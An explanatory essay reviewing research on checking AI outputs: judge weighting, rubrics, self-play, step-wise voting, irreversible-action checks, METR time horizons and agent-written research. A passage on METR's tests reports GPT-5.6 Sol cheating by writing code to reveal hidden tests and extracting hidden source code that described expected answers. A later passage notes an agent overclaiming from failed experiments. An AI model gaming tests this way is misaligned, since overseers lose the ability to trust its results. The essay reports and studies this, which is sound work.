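Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, and judges B and C are each right 70% of the time. Then A agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and B and C agree with each other 58% of the time. If every judge is right more often than wrong, only one set of accuracies fits these three figures, so a program can calculate the accuracies from the agreement rates. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem with many judges. It also needs a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often candidates are correct.

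The calculation can be badly wrong if judges share mistakes. Suppose B and C are still right 70% of the time, but they make many of the same errors and so agree 82% of the time. The same equations now give an accuracy of 70% for A and 90% for B and C, the reverse of their true accuracies.

Even so, Weaver did very well on the benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Weaver chose among 100 candidates from Llama 3.3 70B.

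| Method | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4 | 42.9 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1 | 41.3 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 72.1 |
| Perfect selection | 91.9 | 81.0 |

Shared errors evidently did not ruin the method here, and weighting the judges mattered far more than having several. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. The small model kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for checking.

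However, all four benchmarks have fixed answers, and Weaver had trouble with a harder set of competition problems where few candidates were correct. One refinement sorts questions by their share of correct candidates, which a user without ground truth would not know. In the legal example, 33 judges reading the same memo would all lack the amendment, so many would make the same mistake, and Weaver could treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

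### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrower ones. Using a rubric involves writing the criteria, grading a candidate on each and combining the grades. The method depends on the list covering what matters and the grader applying it correctly.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria by their source. Some, such as "recommends one course of action", come from the task. Others, such as "checks whether a later agreement changed the contract", come from mistakes in earlier outputs. A third group comes from outside knowledge, such as statutes or professional standards. The criterion about later agreements would expose the flawed memo, but a lawyer might think of adding it only after seeing a similar mistake.

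The survey separates grading rubrics that score a few broad qualities from those made up of yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions are easier to apply consistently, but the grader can still accept a superficial answer. If the memo says nobody amended the contract, a judge that reads only the memo may mark the criterion as met.

Adding up the grades can hide a fatal mistake. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The flawed memo fails only the one about later agreements and scores 90%. A sound memo fails two criteria about clarity and scores 80%, so the system picks the flawed one. A rubric can avoid this by treating essential criteria as requirements, as engineering benchmarks treat safety limits, but somebody has to know in advance which criteria are essential.

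Most recent research on rubrics uses them to train models. In Rubrics as Rewards, a method by Gunjal and colleagues, a model judge grades each answer against a rubric, and the grade becomes the reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a 2026 successor, a fixed copy of the original model instead compares answers in pairs on one criterion at a time, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the rest equally, so with five criteria, the newest has a weight of one half and the other four have one eighth each.

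The gradual schedule is meant to prevent overoptimisation. When the researchers trained story-writing models on one criterion each, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the newly trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The two rubric methods were compared with each other only by GPT-5.2, which chose the newer method's stories 71.4% of the time.

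A model judge could also give conflicting results depending on whether it compared stories directly or scored them with a rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the newer method's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 versus 40.8).

On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the newer method improved the original model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for Rubrics as Rewards. The gains were 25.4% and 7.5%, respectively, on a part of the test whose criteria several medical professionals had validated. But the researchers built their training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the higher scores partly reflect the model learning what the test rewards, and they don't show that patients would get better advice.

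### Practising on invented problems

*Test-Time Self-Play* improves the generator without scoring its answers to the problem at hand. The system generates related problems whose answers it can check, trains on them to adapt the model to that single problem, and then returns to the original. It needs a language model and, for the programming problems in the paper, a Python interpreter.

Each round has four steps:

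1. One copy of the model, the *proposer*, reads the target problem and drafts a related problem along with a program that solves it.
2. The proposer rewrites the problem statement to match what the program does and adds test inputs. The interpreter runs the program on these inputs, and its outputs become the answer key.
3. Another copy, the *solver*, attempts the new problem and earns a reward if its program passes every test.
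4. The system updates both copies. The proposer earns most for problems that the solver gets right half the time.

If s is the solver's success rate, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

A problem that the solver gets right 50% of the time scores 1, while one it gets right 10% or 90% of the time scores 0.2. This keeps the practice problems near the limit of what the solver can do.

For example, one target problem asks, for each number in a list, for the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers from the list that includes it. The invented problems included counting how many of the numbers each divisor divides and finding the largest divisor that divides at least K of them. Together, these lead to a solution of the target problem.

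With no scorer for the target problem, the method raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. The experiment tested Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems that it could already solve at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Almost all the gain was on problems where its success rate was above 10%. The method made almost no difference on the harder ones, so it mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve.

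The method also depends heavily on the interpreter, which returns the real outputs of whatever program the proposer writes. The problem statement then describes that program. No comparable tool returns the verdict in an invented lawsuit, so the model would have to make one up, and the solver would learn to match its guesses. An AI system for legal work could still train on calculating deadlines or interest.

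Engineering looks more promising, because a finite-element program could check answers to invented bracket problems. The researchers suggest trying simulation engines, but their experiments cover only programming. Each target problem also needs its own training run, and the proposer may gradually shift to problems that earn rewards but don't help with the target.

### Refitting a scorer on real outcomes

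A scorer can improve if someone eventually learns how the plans it selected turned out. Reddy M and Karmakar call this *settlement*. They tested it on the short artificial programs from their search experiments, where running a program reveals its quality at once. In each round, the scorer ranked 512 candidates, and the researchers ran the top 32, added the results to the scorer's training data and retrained it. Over ten rounds, the quality of the top choice rose from 0.15 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas it fell from 0.15 to 0.13 with a scorer that was never retrained.

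Results from running 150 programs that the scorer had selected improved it more than results from 1,500 random ones, because the selected programs revealed where the scorer rated its top choices too highly. A larger experiment found a similar tenfold advantage. The advantage did not carry over to real Python programs with a weak scorer, where 240 selected results did no better than 720 random ones.

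Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small model to correct a language model judge's scores, using features of the code and the results of running it. This reduced the average error in the scores of selected programs from 0.35 to 0.15. The selected programs did not get better, because the uncorrected judge already picked a perfect program for 34 of the 40 problems. Giving the judge a list of its own past mistakes instead increased the error to 0.40.

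The experiments would be very hard to reproduce in law. Ten rounds of 32 results make 320 outcomes, which a firm with 20 comparable trials a year would need 16 years to collect. If each round had to wait for the previous round's results, ten rounds at the US median of 30.7 months to trial would take more than 25 years, and the law could change in the meantime.

Forecasts of nearer events would give faster feedback. A lawyer could predict whether the judge will dismiss the claim, or whether the customer will raise its offer before a certain date. A standard score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Over many cases, forecasters score best by stating the probability they actually believe.

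Forecasts in the artificial programs became more specific as well as more accurate, which eases the worry that such a rule encourages vague forecasts close to the average. However, even good forecasts about the strategies lawyers used don't show what the alternatives would have achieved.

### Is checking a plan easier than producing one?

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), disagree about how much easier it is to judge a plan than to produce one. This matters to them because people may soon want to hand alignment research to AI systems.

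In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argued that verifying work is much easier than generating it in almost every area of research and development. He therefore thought people could probably check an AI system's contributions to alignment research, including ones they could not have produced themselves.

Wentworth objected later that year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argued that the intuition comes from problems like Sudoku, which belong to a class called NP, roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Because these problems are selected for being easy to check, they don't show that checking is easier than solving in general. As a counterexample, he pointed out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

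Christiano replied in the comments that the intuition comes from everyday work, where reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one and people can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. He thought the stopping example was about borderline cases. A customer who can't tell whether a delivered pile of sand is more than six feet tall can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for one that stops more obviously.

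Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when something is searching for candidates that will fool the checker, because the checker then has to judge every possible candidate correctly. Asking for another attempt gives the search another chance to find a candidate that the checker misjudges. He also argued that paper review seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake.

The flawed memo supports parts of both arguments. If the lawyer isn't sure that the damages limit still applies, she can ask the AI system to attach every later agreement between the companies. She will then find the amendment in a few minutes, even if she could not have written the memo, as Christiano would expect. But she has to think to ask. If the system writes fifty memos and she rejects every one with a visible flaw, the rest are either sound or wrong in ways she can't see. This is Wentworth's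 problem, and it arises even if the system isn't trying to deceive her.

How much a reviewer's misses matter depends partly on how many plans are flawed to begin with, as with the precision ceiling. If a reviewer misses one flawed plan in ten, the reviewer's approvals can be quite reliable on familiar work but very unreliable on a hard new problem where most plans fail.

The two researchers draw different conclusions about delegation. Christiano expects useful help from AI systems partly because he thinks people can evaluate research. He also helped develop *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge and earn rewards for exposing flaws in each other's answers. In the legal example, the opposing system would only have to produce the amendment.

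*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that a client's own understanding limits what they can get from delegation, because someone who doesn't understand a problem can't tell good work from bad. An alignment plan might produce an AI system that behaves well in every test and badly once people rely on it. Unlike the amendment, such a flaw may not be written down anywhere, and the reviewer might not understand another system's explanation of it.

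Experiments with model judges don't settle the question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that small models could pick stories that GPT-5.2 rated better than the average story they wrote. But the paper counts any improvement from selection as a gap between generating and verifying, and even a judge only slightly better than chance would produce some improvement. The agent judge took much longer to check a run than the original agent took to produce it, and still made mistakes.

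The eigenvalue program suggests that confirming a known flaw is much easier than ruling out unknown ones, a narrower claim that both sides could accept. After the judge had found the failing matrix, anyone could confirm the error with a few multiplications. But if all 4,083 matrices had passed, the program could still have been wrong on the next one.

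## Reliability on long tasks, with and without checks on each step

The eigenvalue program had one hidden flaw. A system that works for hours or days has many more chances to introduce one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The system then completes the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

Checking each step helps a lot, even if the check is imperfect. Suppose each attempt at a step is correct 99% of the time, a verifier accepts every correct step and 10% of wrong ones, and the system retries a step until the verifier accepts it. An accepted step is then correct with probability 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1), or 99.9%, and all 100 steps are correct about 90% of the time. Retries add only about one attempt to the whole task.

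The system can also work without a verifier by making three attempts at each step and taking the majority answer. If errors are independent, at least two of the three attempts are wrong in only about 3 in 10,000 steps.

| Method | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 0.004% |
| Verifier that accepts 10% of wrong steps | 90% | 36% |
| Majority of three independent attempts | 97% | 74% |

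However, voting is very sensitive to shared errors. If the three attempts always make the same mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly stays at 37%. If they share only one mistake in ten, that chance is 88%.

Checking only the finished result is much less efficient than checking each step, even if the check is exact, because the system has to start again after every failure. It would need 2.7 full attempts on average for the 100-step task and about 23,000 for the 1,000-step task. With an exact check on each step, the 1,000-step task would take about 1,010 step attempts.

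These figures apply only when the system can divide the task into steps, detect a wrong step immediately, and undo it. A lawsuit often meets none of these conditions. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a program can make moves one at a time and undo them, but it may not detect until much later that a legal move led away from the solution.

### Mistakes that appear later

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. With help from a language model and human experts, they traced each failed run to the first mistake the agent never recovered from. On BrowseComp, one of the question sets they used, about 78% of failures began when the agent was choosing where to search.

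For example, the clues in a question might fit three scientists. The agent picks one and looks up her employers, papers and prizes. If she is the wrong scientist, each lookup can be accurate and pass a check while the run is heading for the wrong answer. On GAIA, another set of questions, only about 6% of failures began this way, so how common the problem is depends heavily on the task.

Zhou and colleagues' system, HypoSearch, lists up to five directions, explores each one separately on a limited budget, and compares the evidence before committing to one. With Qwen3.5-122B, this raised accuracy on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Picking the most confident answer from five full runs reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from exploring more than once. But HypoSearch used about 29% fewer tool calls than a majority vote over five full runs.

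### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on each step of a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

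The MAKER system uses separate calls to a language model for each move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the next call starts from there. This keeps long histories out of the prompt, where they tend to make models less accurate.

For each move, MAKER repeats three steps:

1. It asks the model for an answer.
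2. It discards the answer if it is very long or in the wrong format, since both suggest that the model got confused.
3. Otherwise, it counts the answer as a vote, and stops once one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

If the model gives the correct answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer. For the 20-disk puzzle, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of four gives 99%. A task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total computation grows in proportion to s × ln s. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the computation by about 2,000.

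The voting is efficient only if the steps are small, because two calls that each produce several moves agree only if every move matches. With p = 0.99 and the same required lead, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that 100 moves per call would cost 2.7 times as much as one move per call, and 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much.

MAKER solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough to choose each move. Some more expensive reasoning models would have cost more overall even if they had never made a mistake.

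The model's errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long and badly formatted answers, and it fell when the system discarded them. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

### Steps without an agreed answer

MAKER shows that voting can make a very long procedure reliable if the model usually gets the next step right. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, so the model only had to follow it. They also knew the correct move in every position, which let them measure the model's accuracy beforehand and choose the required voting lead. They acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably language models carry out long tasks.

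Suppose the customer in the software lawsuit offers to settle for $900,000. One call to the model recommends accepting, another recommends countering with $700,000, and a third recommends waiting for the judge's ruling. If every call suggests a slightly different counteroffer, no answer may get enough votes ahead of the others to be chosen. Grouping similar answers would help, but the choice of groups could decide which answer wins, as with the ten memos.

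A reply that clearly wins the vote could also be wrong. If the model recommends the best reply 40% of the time and one particular bad reply 60% of the time, voting until one reply leads by three votes selects the best reply only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage. MAKER works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. In a disputed case, the lawyer cannot test whether this is true.

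Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small enough steps. They have started to test a version in which models divide up the problem themselves. Early results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but multiplication also has a single correct answer.

### Irreversible actions

An AI system can redraft a motion to dismiss any number of times, but once a lawyer files it, the customer who sued knows the company's argument. Retrying doesn't help with steps that can't be undone, so the system has to decide beforehand whether to act, check, decline or ask a person.

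*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should check stored information before acting on it. In one example, an agent has a shipping address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being out of date. A check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, and declining to ship loses $20 of business. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

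| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship at once | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $2 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $8.80 | $20 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $21 | $20 |

The agent should ship at once if the possible loss is below $40, check the address first if the loss is between $40 and $3,240, and decline if it is higher. If the possible loss is $5,000, an address that passes the check still has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of $29. The agent would decline even if the address passed, so paying for the check would waste money. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does.

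Asking a person is often slower but more reliable than an automatic check. If asking the customer costs $5 and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, the expected cost of the $5,000 shipment falls to about $7.50. An agent should ask a person mainly when a mistake would be very expensive and the automatic checks are not reliable enough.

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a system that chooses checks on this principle. They tested it on simulated tasks, such as sending messages and changing phone settings, after deliberately making some of the stored information wrong or hard to check.

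| Policy | Cases with a harmful action | Cases with any action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 |
| Fixed selection of checks | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 |

AMV-Guard prevented every harmful action in these cases and allowed every safe action the agent proposed. The table leaves out cases where the agent misunderstood the request or planned the wrong action. With those included, 7% of all runs still caused harm.

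The results were weaker in a second environment, AppWorld, where Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of the system. Harmful actions fell from 19% of cases to 8%, but the system also blocked about 30% of safe actions. The agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% when it always acted. How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes would do.

### Do better generators need less checking?

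One objection is that generators are improving quickly, so they will soon need much less search and checking. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90% without a verifier. Search also adds less when the generator is already strong. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, choosing among five attempts raised GPT-5.5's success rate on command-line tasks by only 3.4 percentage points.

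Models have also become much better at long tasks. METR, which tests AI systems' abilities, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that it completes successfully 50% of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

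But a time horizon also depends on a scorer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mainly on how METR counted such attempts:

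| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so data on long tasks would be scarce even without cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

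How cheating is counted makes a large difference to anyone who needs high reliability. If we assume, as a simplification, that the chance of failure is the same for each hour of work, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. With a horizon of 270 hours, that limit would rise to almost four hours. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is closest to what most users want, but this still overestimates the model's reliability if some cheating goes undetected.

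### Automatic tests and human review

Code can also pass its tests without any cheating and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automatic tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code.) Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

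The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, success rates based on the maintainers' judgement were 24 percentage points lower than those based on the tests.

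Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the original bug. On a long task, a defect of this kind is worse than a failed test, because the agent doesn't notice it and builds the next steps on it.

METR found a similar result in an earlier comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 real programming tasks. METR staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found that none were ready to use. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

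METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the larger comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may do better. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers seemed to be growing, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best when released.

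OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that project tests can also reject valid solutions, because programmers write them to check one specific change. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 bugs and found a valid change for only one bug.

### Research with no test to pass

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied longer projects with no automatic test of success. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to specialised processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

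The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request to make the papers more readable. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

One agent worked on detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. It tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work, which six failed attempts could not establish. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

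This difference between engineering and research fits the assumption behind step checks that mistakes can be detected as they happen. When a program crashes, the agent immediately learns that something is wrong and can try again. But if the agent abandons a good idea because of a small, poorly chosen experiment, it sees no failure, and the rest of the project can continue in the wrong direction.

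The agents had reviewers, including a separate model that read each draft as a conference referee would. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside review tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. The model reviewer did not prevent the failure, because the agents never produced a paper good enough for it to accept. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the model reviewer might have rejected any paper, since it was never given a good one.

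Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core research team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, though that agent found better data. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.

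### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers can train models on huge numbers of maths and programming problems because programs can score the answers. If the resulting skill carried over fully to law or research, the lack of automatic scoring in those fields would matter less.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) provides some support for this. It cites several studies in which better reasoning also helped with tasks that don't seem to require it. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check. The paper's own method turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can check which answer the model picks.

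*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested transfer more directly by training small language models on different kinds of prompts, with rewards from either a verifier or a reward model. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved maths and programming almost as much as training on maths with a verifier. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. With a verifier, improvement on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the training prompts. Larger gains required a reward model and grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

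Skill learned on checkable tasks therefore seems to carry over only in part. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which wrote single answers without extended reasoning, so larger models working on long tasks could behave differently. The scores for open-ended answers also came from judges, whose preferences may not match real results. A test of transfer to legal strategy would have the same problem, because researchers would need a way to tell which strategies were good.
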